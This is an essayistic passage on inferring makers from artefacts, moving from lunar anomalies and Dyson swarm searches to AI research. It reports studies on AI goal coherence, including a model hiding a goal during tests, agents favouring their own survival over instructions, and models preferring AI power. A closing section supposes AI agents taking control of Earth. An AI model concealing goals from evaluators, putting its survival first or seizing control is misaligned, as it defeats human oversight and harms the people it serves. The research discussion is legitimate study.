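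The builders were also all human, with the same legs, much the same social needs and the same planet's materials. An AI whose machines communicated by radio would have no reason to reproduce an exponent that comes from walking, but we could still use the same method to predict how much space its machines would fill. Suppose N machines were spread through a volume V and had to travel to exchange parts. The effort of travelling would grow with the cube root of V and the benefit with N/V. Balancing the two gives V ∝ N^(3/4), so twice as many machines would fill 68 per cent more space, unless the need to get rid of heat forced them further apart.

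Planning also removes one cause of diversity. Natural selection can't return an aye-aye to the form of its distant ancestors and then give it a beak, because every intermediate form has to work well enough to survive. An agent that plans can abandon a poor design and start again, so its results should depend less on its history. But it can also consider many designs that no animal or human society ever had, which could increase diversity.

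The evidence for convergence is strongest for functions, such as forming an image or keeping records. It is fairly good for the overall form of networks and, with the exceptions above, for how quantities such as area grow with population. It is weak for materials, style and detailed design, which depend more on what the builders already had and often have little effect on performance. If an agent had to connect scattered mines and power stations, we could reasonably expect a network with some loops but far fewer links than possible. It would be much harder to predict which sites the agent would connect directly or what it would make the links from.

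## Recognising artefacts without knowing their purpose

Archaeologists who measure ancient towns already know that people built them. Someone who finds a strange object on another planet first has to decide whether anybody made it at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the calculation:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × P(feature | made) ÷ P(feature | natural)

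The odds compare "somebody made this" with "nature produced this". P(feature | made) is the probability that an artefact would have the feature, and P(feature | natural) is the probability that a natural object would. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

Suppose you find a boulder on the Moon with flat faces that meet at right angles. Suppose also that one boulder-sized object in ten million is an unknown artefact, that half of such artefacts have right-angled faces, and that one natural boulder in 100,000 does. The right angles are then very strong evidence of an artefact, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.00001, or 50,000, but they only raise the odds from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 200. Ten million boulder-sized objects would include about 100 natural boulders with right-angled faces and only about one artefact, which has a 50% chance of having them.

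A second feature with the same ratio, such as a row of evenly spaced holes, would raise the odds to 250 to 1 in favour of a maker. This figure holds only if the two features occur independently in natural rocks. If one kind of cooling lava tends to produce both, the holes add very little evidence.

An observer who doesn't know the maker's purpose has to average P(feature | made), the probability of seeing a feature if the object was made, over all the purposes the maker might have had. That average is highest for things that builders with many different goals would want, such as pipes and cables. A radio signal that looks just like heat radiation is about as probable if it was made as if it arose naturally, so receiving it hardly changes the odds that it was made.

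### Pulsars and chipped stones

P(feature | natural) is often the hardest number to estimate, because it depends partly on processes that nobody has discovered yet. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell noticed radio pulses coming from a fixed point in the sky every 1.34 seconds. Their timing was steady to better than one part in ten million, and no known star did anything similar. Bell and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, half-jokingly labelled the source LGM-1, for "little green men". Hewish checked for the slight changes in timing that a transmitter on an orbiting planet would cause, but found only those caused by the Earth's motion. Then Bell found a second source in a different part of the sky, and it seemed unlikely that two civilisations had chosen the same odd way to signal at the same time. Astronomers soon worked out that the sources, now called pulsars, were spinning neutron stars, the collapsed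 remains of massive stars, whose beams sweep past us like a lighthouse's.

Bell and Hewish were right that no natural source they knew of would pulse like that. But an observer should always reserve some probability for natural causes nobody has thought of. If there is one chance in a thousand that an unknown natural process would produce such pulses, the likelihood ratio in favour of an artificial source can't exceed 1,000, however badly the known processes fit.

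Archaeologists had a similar problem with eoliths, or "dawn stones". In the late nineteenth century Benjamin Harrison, a grocer in Kent, collected crudely chipped flints from very old gravels, and several eminent geologists accepted them as tools. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule found very similar flints coming out of a machine that churned chalk and water to make cement, where they had knocked against each other. In 1939 Alfred Barnes proposed a better test, which works only on a collection of stones and uses the angles at which flakes broke off. In collections that people had made, no more than about a quarter of the angles were obtuse, while natural breakage produced a much higher proportion.

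Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues (2016), in *Wild monkeys flake stone tools*, showed that wild bearded capuchins in Brazil deliberately break stones and unintentionally produce sharp-edged flakes. According to the University of Oxford's *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes* (2016), the monkeys seem to be after minerals or lichen. Nobody has seen them use the flakes. Scientific American's *Wild Monkeys’ Stone “Tools” Force a Rethink of Human Uniqueness* reports that the 111 pieces in the study had scoop-shaped fractures, and that the monkeys often knocked several flakes off one rock. Both features had seemed to be hallmarks of human work. Scientific American's *Monkeys Make Stone “Tools”* raises doubts about the stones at Pedra Furada, an archaeological site near the monkeys' home.

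An archaeologist who mistook these flakes for knives would still be right that something had been striking stones on purpose, because waste can reveal an agent just as tools can.

*Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) studies 357 pieces of stone that another capuchin species left behind while cracking nuts, and compares them with pieces from nut-cracking macaques in Thailand and with early human tools. In one overall comparison, both monkey collections fell within the range of early human ones. But the monkeys' flakes varied more in size, were more likely to have one face that was entirely the stone's original outer surface, and had broken off at wider angles.

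A large collection of flakes can settle whether people made them, even if each flake alone is almost no evidence. If each flake favoured a human maker by only 1.2 to 1, fifty independent flakes would favour one by about 9,000 to 1. Flakes from one site share the same rock and history, so they aren't fully independent and the real figure would be lower.

### Anomalies on the Moon

An observer can learn what natural ground looks like and pick out whatever doesn't fit, without having to guess what artefacts look like. Lesnikowski, Bickel and Angerhausen (2020), in *Unsupervised Distribution Learning for Lunar Surface Anomaly Detection*, tried this with NASA photographs of the Moon. Their program compresses each patch of 64 by 64 pixels into a much shorter code, then rebuilds the patch from that code. Since almost all the patches it learns from show ordinary terrain, it rebuilds dust and craters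 well but unusual things, such as a lander, badly. The anomaly score is the difference between the original patch and the rebuilt one.

Lesnikowski and colleagues tuned the program on 2,000 patches around the Apollo 17 landing site. Six of these contained human hardware that nobody had labelled, so the program was not tuned only on natural ground. They then ran it without further tuning on 8,000 patches around the Apollo 15 site, ten of which contained hardware. The three highest-scoring patches all contained hardware, and someone checking the patches in order of score would have found all ten after about 180.

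The score measures how unusual a patch would be if it were natural, not how likely a maker would be to produce it. *A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies* (Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version trained on 52 million patches at 13 landing and crash sites. This version flagged most of the patches with hardware, but natural features such as volcanic pits scored higher, partly because a lander fills less of the patch. It also flagged two places that people had already noticed as odd, an outcrop that sheds boulders and a spot with two angular boulders, probably left by an impact.

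An earlier thesis, *Unsupervised Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection on the Surface of the Moon* (Kelahan, 2025), listed about 270,000 highly anomalous features for experts to check. Even if a hundred of them were hardware, one picked at random would have a 99.96 per cent chance of being natural.

Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, also recommend using programs trained on human-built structures, such as the Ziggurat of Ur and Inca farming terraces. These programs can estimate P(feature | made), but only for makers who build roughly as we do. Henrique and colleagues say nobody has yet found even a candidate for an alien structure on another body in the solar system. However, most of those surfaces still lack images sharp enough to rule artefacts out.

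### Searching for waste heat

The main search for very large alien structures also looks for a by-product, waste heat. A Dyson swarm gives off heat whatever its owners want, so astronomers can search for one without guessing its purpose. If a swarm absorbs a fraction γ of its star's light, the star appears dimmer by that fraction and the swarm re-emits the same amount of energy as infrared.

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for this pattern among about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. They calculated how ordinary stars would look with swarms at 100 to 700 K that caught at least a tenth of the light. They then compared these 220,745 models with real measurements and removed stars that failed further checks:

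| Check | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs | about 5,000,000 |
| Detected at both of the longer infrared wavelengths | about 320,000 |
| Close match to a swarm model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, strong flickering or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Clear infrared signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

Of the last 361 stars rejected, 328 overlapped with another source. The seven candidates, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars.

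Suazo and colleagues note that their model of a swarm is mathematically identical to a simple model of a thin disc of dust. The brightness measurements therefore fit both explanations equally well (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the choice depends on the prior odds. Astronomers have rarely seen dusty discs around red dwarfs, but they have never confirmed a swarm anywhere.

A third explanation, that the infrared glow comes from distant galaxies behind the stars, fits better. Some galaxies are so dusty that they are bright in infrared and almost invisible in ordinary light. If one lies behind a star and within about six arcseconds of it on the sky (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), the infrared survey blurs the two together, and the galaxy's glow appears to come from the star. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*,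 found radio sources close to A, B and G and suggested that such galaxies could explain all seven candidates. Sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source* (2025) showed that the source near G was an active galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then found strong evidence of contamination for B and C and weaker evidence for A. In July 2026, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, in *Project Hephaistos*, published James Webb Space Telescope images of D and E. Each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away that accounts for the extra infrared. That leaves only F with no sign of contamination. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars themselves are ordinary red dwarfs.

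The original search allowed for background galaxies but underestimated them. Suazo and colleagues put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 1.2 in 100,000. They expected two or three cases among the roughly 200,000 stars with detections at the longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have had detections only because a galaxy lay behind them. Using the same chance for all five million stars gives 60 cases. This is an overestimate, because the other checks would have caught many of them, but nobody has yet counted the faint dusty galaxies that would pass those checks.

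Even a few chance alignments that passed the checks would make a natural explanation more likely for a typical candidate. Suppose one star in 100 million has a swarm. A sample of five million stars would then contain 0.05 swarms on average. If six chance alignments passed the checks, a typical candidate would be at least 120 times more likely to be an alignment than a swarm.

### Assembly theory

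The chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues have proposed a more general test, called assembly theory. It is meant to show whether selection, either by evolution or by a maker, produced an object, even if nobody knows its purpose.

The test starts with the assembly index, which is the smallest number of joins needed to build something from basic parts, when you can reuse anything you have already built. For example, you can build ABRACADABRA from single letters in seven joins. Six of them make ABRACAD, with ABRA as an intermediate step, and the seventh adds another ABRA to the end. The theory then considers how many copies there are. Chance can easily produce one complicated object, but it is very unlikely to produce the same complicated object thousands of times. For a collection of N objects, the total assembly is

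A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) ÷ N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th type of object and nᵢ is its number of copies. A unique boulder contributes nothing, however intricate, because nᵢ − 1 is zero. A salt crystal has a low index for its size because it repeats one simple unit. A mobile phone has a high index and millions of copies.

In 2021 Cronin's group tested the idea on molecules in samples from living things, the laboratory and a meteorite. Only samples that came from life contained molecules with an index above about 15.

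Hector Zenil and colleagues replied that the index is essentially a form of data compression, and that standard compression methods separate the same molecules at least as well. Supporters of the theory answer that the index counts possible construction steps and can rank objects differently from those methods. In 2024 the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated indices well above 15 for some molecular units in minerals that form without life. Walker, Cronin and colleagues answered that the threshold applies to values measured in a sample, not to calculated ones.

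Hazen's objection is more serious for an observer on an alien planet. The threshold of 15 is based on the natural chemistry that researchers have tested so far, so it has the same weakness as Bell and Hewish's knowledge of stars in 1967. An observer also couldn't use a high score to tell a factory from a forest, since selection produces both. There is no agreed list of basic parts for anything as large as a factory. The theory would also miss an agent's machines if each was one of a kind, fitted to its own piece of material.

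### Is a storm as sophisticated as a phone mast?

Wolfram thinks complexity can't identify technology. In the Wolfram Institute essay, he imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on a planet, like those in Jupiter's Great Red Spot. It sends in a probe and the pattern changes. The spacecraft responds to the change, and soon the two are having a kind of conversation. The spacecraft then visits Earth, where it exchanges signals with a mobile-phone mast. Both exchanges are physical processes. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of our brains and machines. He concludes that technology is set apart by serving human purposes, and these change over time, so people a few hundred years ago would have struggled to see the point of a treadmill.

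Sophisticated behaviour is a poor mark of an artefact, because natural systems such as storms can show it too. Evidence for a builder depends instead on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if something built it with how probable it is if nature produced it. Swirls are common in the atmospheres of giant planets, so they are likely to occur without a builder. No known natural process produces kilometres of uniform metal pipe, so a pipe like that is far better evidence of a builder than a storm is, even though it computes hardly anything.

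An artefact could be harder to recognise if it relied mostly on a natural process. Wolfram's essay says engineers restrict most of today's technology to steps they can foresee, but suggests that somebody could use an electrical storm to charge a battery or solve equations. An agent that was good at using natural processes might run its calculations on the weather, with a few pieces of metal to put in the problem and read out the answer. An observer could easily miss the metal and mistake the computer for an ordinary storm.

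### Natural explanations that never run out

Some people worry that scientists would explain away a real artefact. In *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity*, Ćirković (2022) quotes the philosopher Lewis White Beck, who thought in 1971 that Occam's razor would always tempt us to call a Dyson sphere natural. He also quotes the astronomer Malcolm Longair, who wrote that there is "no limit to the ingenuity" of astronomers in reconciling theory with observation.

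Bayes' rule gives some protection against this. A theory flexible enough to fit any observation must divide its probability among all of them, so it makes each one unlikely. A more specific natural explanation usually has consequences that researchers can check. Zackrisson and colleagues could have found nothing next to D and E, but they found two galaxies.

Ćirković also criticises how people argue for artefacts. His main example is ʻOumuamua, a small object from outside the solar system that passed the Sun in 2017. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested that it was a solar sail, a thin sheet that sunlight pushes along. Ćirković points out that "an alien artefact and a solar sail" can't be more probable than "an alien artefact". Yet when he informally polled about a dozen astrobiologists, they made the mistake of judging it more probable even more often than the participants in the classic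 experiment on this error. The more specific hypothesis is tempting because it explains the object's odd properties better, but the detail that lets it do so also lowers its prior probability.

The philosopher Christopher Cowie argued that solar sails are more likely to exist than Dyson spheres, because anyone who can build a sphere can build a sail. Ćirković replies that the same reasoning would lead an alien observer to expect more horse chariots than jet aircraft on Earth, which is wrong because new technology tends to replace old. He adds that observers all over the galaxy could see a Dyson sphere, whereas a probe would be visible only from within the planetary system it visited. This seems right, although he also thinks a sphere might last for millions of years without maintenance, which is doubtful because collisions would quickly destroy an untended swarm.

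### What an empty sky shows

If candidate F also turns out to be natural, Project Hephaistos will have found no swarms among five million stars. With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the fraction of stars with a swarm is then roughly three divided by the number of stars searched. If the project would have noticed every swarm of the kind it was looking for, that limit is one star in 1.7 million. If it would have noticed only a tenth of them, the limit weakens to about one in 170,000.

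Neither limit covers swarms that the search couldn't detect. Very cold shells at 30 K and compact ones at 1,200 K fall outside its temperature range. Suazo and colleagues also removed stars that flickered strongly, so they would have rejected a swarm whose pieces were large enough to cause noticeable dips in the starlight.

We also can't infer from a null result why there are no swarms. The fraction of stars with a visible swarm depends on how many ever had a capable agent, how many of those agents built a swarm, and how long the swarms lasted. One star in ten million would have a swarm if one in ten million had an agent and every agent built a lasting swarm, or if one in a thousand had an agent and one agent in 10,000 built a lasting swarm. Finding no swarms is therefore evidence against large-scale building only if we have other reasons to think that capable agents are common.

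According to Henrique and colleagues, the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that self-copying probes could spread across the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. He took the lack of any trace of them as a sign that spacefaring civilisations are rare. His argument assumes that such civilisations would expand, so it can't be used as evidence that they would.

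## Evidence from present AI systems

We have no alien engineers to study, but we have many AI systems, although their developers can't reliably tell what goals they have. If these systems pursue steady goals, the arguments about shared means probably apply to their successors. If they mostly switch between unrelated projects, an uncontrolled AI might leave unfinished buildings and unconnected pipes across a planet.

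The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) uses the name "hot mess theory" for the possibility that goal-directed agents would leave random-looking results. Humans, apparently the smartest creatures, undermine their own plans and keep changing their objectives. The usual story, in which an AI covers the Earth with paperclip factories, assumes that a superintelligence would instead be extremely consistent. Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues found a way to measure inconsistency in AI systems.

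### The same mistake or a new one each time

Suppose three robots each have to dig wells at a marked spot. The first always digs five metres east of it. The second digs one metre east half the time and seven metres east the other half. The third is equally likely to dig five metres east or five metres west.

All three have the same average squared error, 25. It has two parts. Bias is the distance from the mark to the average position of a robot's wells, and variance is how widely the wells scatter around that average:

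error = bias² + variance

| Where the robot digs | Bias² | Variance | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 m east | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m or 7 m east | 16 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 5 m east or 5 m west | 0 | 25 | 1 |

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls the last column error-incoherence. A system that scores 0 makes the same mistake every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, and one that scores 1 makes mistakes with no consistent direction.

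Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. These models date from 2025 and write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, bias meant favouring a particular wrong answer and variance meant switching between answers. For the repairs, the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed.

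The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. This comparison is better evidence, but a long argument can plausibly lead to a wider range of answers than a short one, so the cause may partly lie in the questions.

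Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest ones, consistency stayed level or fell, though the trend was noisy.

Averaging several attempts reduces error-incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If squared bias is 4 and variance is 16, error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging sixteen attempts lowers the variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers, but note that this is often impractical in the real world, where actions can't be reset. An agent can't pour a foundation sixteen times and take the average, but it could draw up sixteen plans and compare them first.

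### Teaching a network to walk downhill

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a network learns the right target before it learns to reach it reliably. They trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it harder to descend. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

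Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but as size increased, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. This means their ability to identify where the bottom was improved faster than their ability to reach it consistently.

The networks always took their most likely next step, so the variance here comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts. The experiment therefore resembles a test of Flint's definition of an optimising system, which has to reach a small target from many starting points. By that definition, the larger networks were better optimisers, even though variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

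### Accidents in a power plant

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at hard tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary for a wider audience, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a system by mistake, because better training would make the system pursue those goals more reliably.

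However, a plant has to be built before it can have an industrial accident, so a visitor to the wreck would still find turbines, cooling pipes and cables, and would easily recognise them as artefacts. A planet would look random only if its agent were too inconsistent to finish much of anything.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, forum writer RobertM objects to the paper's measure, error-incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, though it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as very coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the second point in his reply, but said he would still rather face the first model, because its errors would be less likely to be consistent across copies and over time.

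His answer is reasonable for failures, but the measure leaves out successes. A chess player who wins every game in a different way has made no errors, so the measure ignores how much the games vary. It can also miss a model that hides a goal. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a hidden goal would appear as bias, since the model would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome. But this would happen only if a test gave the model an opportunity to pursue the goal. A model that behaved well throughout the tests would have no error of either kind.

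RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about whether larger models are less coherent. RobertM thinks most of the experiments show larger models becoming more coherent or staying the same. Sohl-Dickstein replies that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings. But one of those settings was the bowl, and the other was a survey from his 2023 essay. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because the survey measured people's impressions, it is poor evidence about how AI systems will develop. The finding about longer reasoning is much stronger, as Sohl-Dickstein also says.

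Another co-author of the paper, replying to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The team revised the paper and the summary to clarify that they had measured only how consistent a model's errors are across attempts.

### Can an erratic agent finish a road?

The 30 attempts at each question were independent, so no attempt could build on another. In a construction project, workers can see what was built earlier and build on it. Whether errors accumulate depends on how often the agent checks its work. Suppose a surveying robot drifts by a metre in a random direction at every step. After 10,000 steps, it will typically be about 100 metres off course. If it corrects its position at a landmark every 100 steps, it will rarely be much more than 10 metres off.

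Hägele and colleagues argue that variance usually accumulates unless something corrects it, but their tests didn't measure how well an agent would correct itself over months of work. Their tests also required tasks with known right answers, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals.

The cause of the variance matters too. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that the Hot Mess paper fails to separate models that lose track of their instructions, models that never check for a danger, and models with bad values. Its author expects lost instructions to explain most of the variance and proposes testing this by repeating the forgotten information just before the model decides, but does not run the test. If the model behaves well after the reminder, its values were not the problem. If the prediction is right, better memory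 could make AI agents considerably more consistent without changing their values.

I think the best reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* came from a commenter, who pointed out that humans may be a hot mess, but they build helicopters and roads, which are very unlikely to arise by accident. The thousands of people who build a road system disagree, change their minds and run over budget, but the result is still easy to recognise. Inconsistent agents can therefore leave recognisable results if they correct enough of their mistakes.

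### Would you prefer a pet parrot?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for steady preferences in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices.

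In their version, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ, to allow for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

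This works only if the choices are consistent. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, for example preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Larger models also came closer to valuing things for what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. The more capable the model, the better its preferences between the situations matched their chances of ending well. When they replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones, the match disappeared. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without force, while the larger ones tended strongly to dislike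 outcomes in which it gained power by force.

These results and the hot mess theory can both be right, because a model can have a stable average preference and still give answers that vary widely. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to find a model's underlying preference, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers differed.

The preferences may be less stable than they look. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking moral questions in several phrasings exposed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would miss, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it.

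A bigger doubt is whether the preferences motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the pairwise questions with seven models and got similarly coherent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices set aside for checking. They then asked the models for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the work without knowing which outcome had been promised for each piece.

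| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other two rule out two simple explanations, that the models couldn't vary the quality of their writing and that the judges couldn't tell the difference. So the rankings are real patterns in what models choose when asked, but the models didn't work towards them as goals. To forecast what an AI would build, it is probably better to study what it does. In support of this, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models' later actions were described much better by preferences inferred from their choices between uncertain actions than by the preferences they stated.

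### Time is a river

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They attribute this mainly to overlapping training data, which is different from instrumental convergence.

This similarity extends to creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used a standard program to score how close in meaning two answers were, with 1 for a perfect match. Answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

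Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these scores exaggerate the effect. A score of 0.8 looks remarkable next to the 0.1 or so for answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of pairs in the original study under one sampling method. Some extra similarity therefore remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

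When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since ancient Greece, and nobody knows how often they would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but suspected that AI had written most of the replies.

A river is no better than a train as a metaphor for time, so the models presumably learned the habit from human writing. The same could happen in engineering wherever many designs work equally well. Two AI systems with different goals might both build steel pylons of a familiar shape because they had learned from the same books. That would make their work easier for us to recognise, at least until they had learned more from their own experiments than from human writing.

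### Habit, reward or reasoning

If two AI systems build the same thing, there are at least three possible explanations, and each predicts a different way to make the similarity go away:

| Why both build pylons | What should stop one of them |
|---|---|
| Shared training data: both learned from texts about pylons | Training it on different texts |
| Shared objectives: both developers rewarded conventional designs | Rewarding it for something else |
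| Instrumental reasoning: pylons help with both goals | Making pylons useless to it |

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a simple grid world. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent reliably fetched the key first. With the door removed, the key was useless but still influenced where the agent went. Someone who saw only the version with the door therefore couldn't tell whether the agent was planning to open it or was just drawn to keys.

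### Shelters, ramps and sugar

In the best-known example of simulated agents building things, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2019 used no human text to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. Neither team got points for using objects. Over many millions of rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to take the ramps away before the seekers could move.

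The hide-and-seek agents had not been trained on text about shelters, so shared training data can't explain their barricades. Both teams also learned to take control of the ramps although their goals were exactly opposed, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. This convergence came partly from the contest, since the hiders took the ramps mainly to keep them from the seekers. The objective also mattered, because agents rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations did much less that a person would recognise as useful.

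A person who knew the rules could probably have predicted the barricades. It was harder to foresee that the seekers would then learn to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, a move Baker's team hadn't realised their simulator allowed.

More recent experiments use language models, which may have learned their behaviour from human writing. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents lived on a grid where they used one unit of energy per turn to stay still and two to move, and died at zero. Nobody told them to survive. The share that obeyed an instruction to fetch treasure fell from 100 to 33 per cent when they had to cross a deadly zone to reach it. An agent that cared only about treasure would value survival only as a way to fetch it, so it would have no reason to give up the treasure to stay alive. The result looks more like a habit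 learned from human writing than like instrumental reasoning.

*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of a simulated community with factories, classes an attack on a neighbour as self-preservation if the attacker needs the food to survive, and as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough. Only power-seeking attacks come close to what people fear from an AI that never stops accumulating resources.

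Different models can also produce very different societies. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes five simulated worlds that the start-up Emergence AI set up with the same roles and starting conditions. Four each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Claude's world was the safest, while Grok's agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. If the usefulness of staying alive were enough to make all agents behave alike, Grok's agents should have lasted longer. But each model had only one world to itself, so it is unclear how much of the difference was luck.

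### Worlds with the physics left out

Minecraft, a video game about digging up blocks and building with them, is closer to the question about the two planets. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that completed the game, which requires a long chain of gathering and crafting. A player normally needs wood to make the first pickaxe, that pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron one to mine diamonds. An agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants iron rails will therefore both start by chopping down trees.

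This is instrumental convergence, but it results from the short list of recipes the game's designers wrote. A real planet offers many more routes to iron, including ones nobody has thought of. The models' training data may also include many guides that tell players to start with wood, which would lead us to expect the same behaviour.

Other tests cover only what models write. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) has a language model read other models' answers and score them from 0 to 1 for signs of goals such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the AI is helping to organise a climate conference. This can show what a model would propose, but a proposal to acquire resources is little evidence of what the model would build to get them, such as a mine.

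Even the simulated worlds lack most of the physical reasons for expecting particular structures. A barricade in hide-and-seek never wears out, and the agents behind it don't have to get rid of waste heat. In Minecraft, a furnace never needs repair. An agent in these worlds has no use for a radiator, a spare part or a power station that balances its mines, so we could learn nothing from its failure to build them about what it would do with a real planet.

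## What this implies for Earth if AI agents took control

AI agents that took control of the Earth would start with working industry, unlike the agents in Minecraft, which start with nothing. They would run in data centres that need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, so whatever they wanted, they would have to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running until they had built something better. The early years are therefore the easiest to predict. The agents would probably add to what is already here, and most of the additions would look familiar to us.

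Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected data centres and power stations to cover the entire surface of the Earth before very long. In a passage from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), which David Stairs quotes in an online essay, Sutskever reasons that a data centre full of AIs much smarter than people would be extremely useful, and that the first thing anyone would ask it to do is build another one.

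### From human workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how quickly AI could expand physical production, divides the growth into three stages. It doesn't assume humans have lost control of AI, since companies and governments would have strong reasons of their own to build the factories. A takeover could therefore happen when the expansion was well under way.

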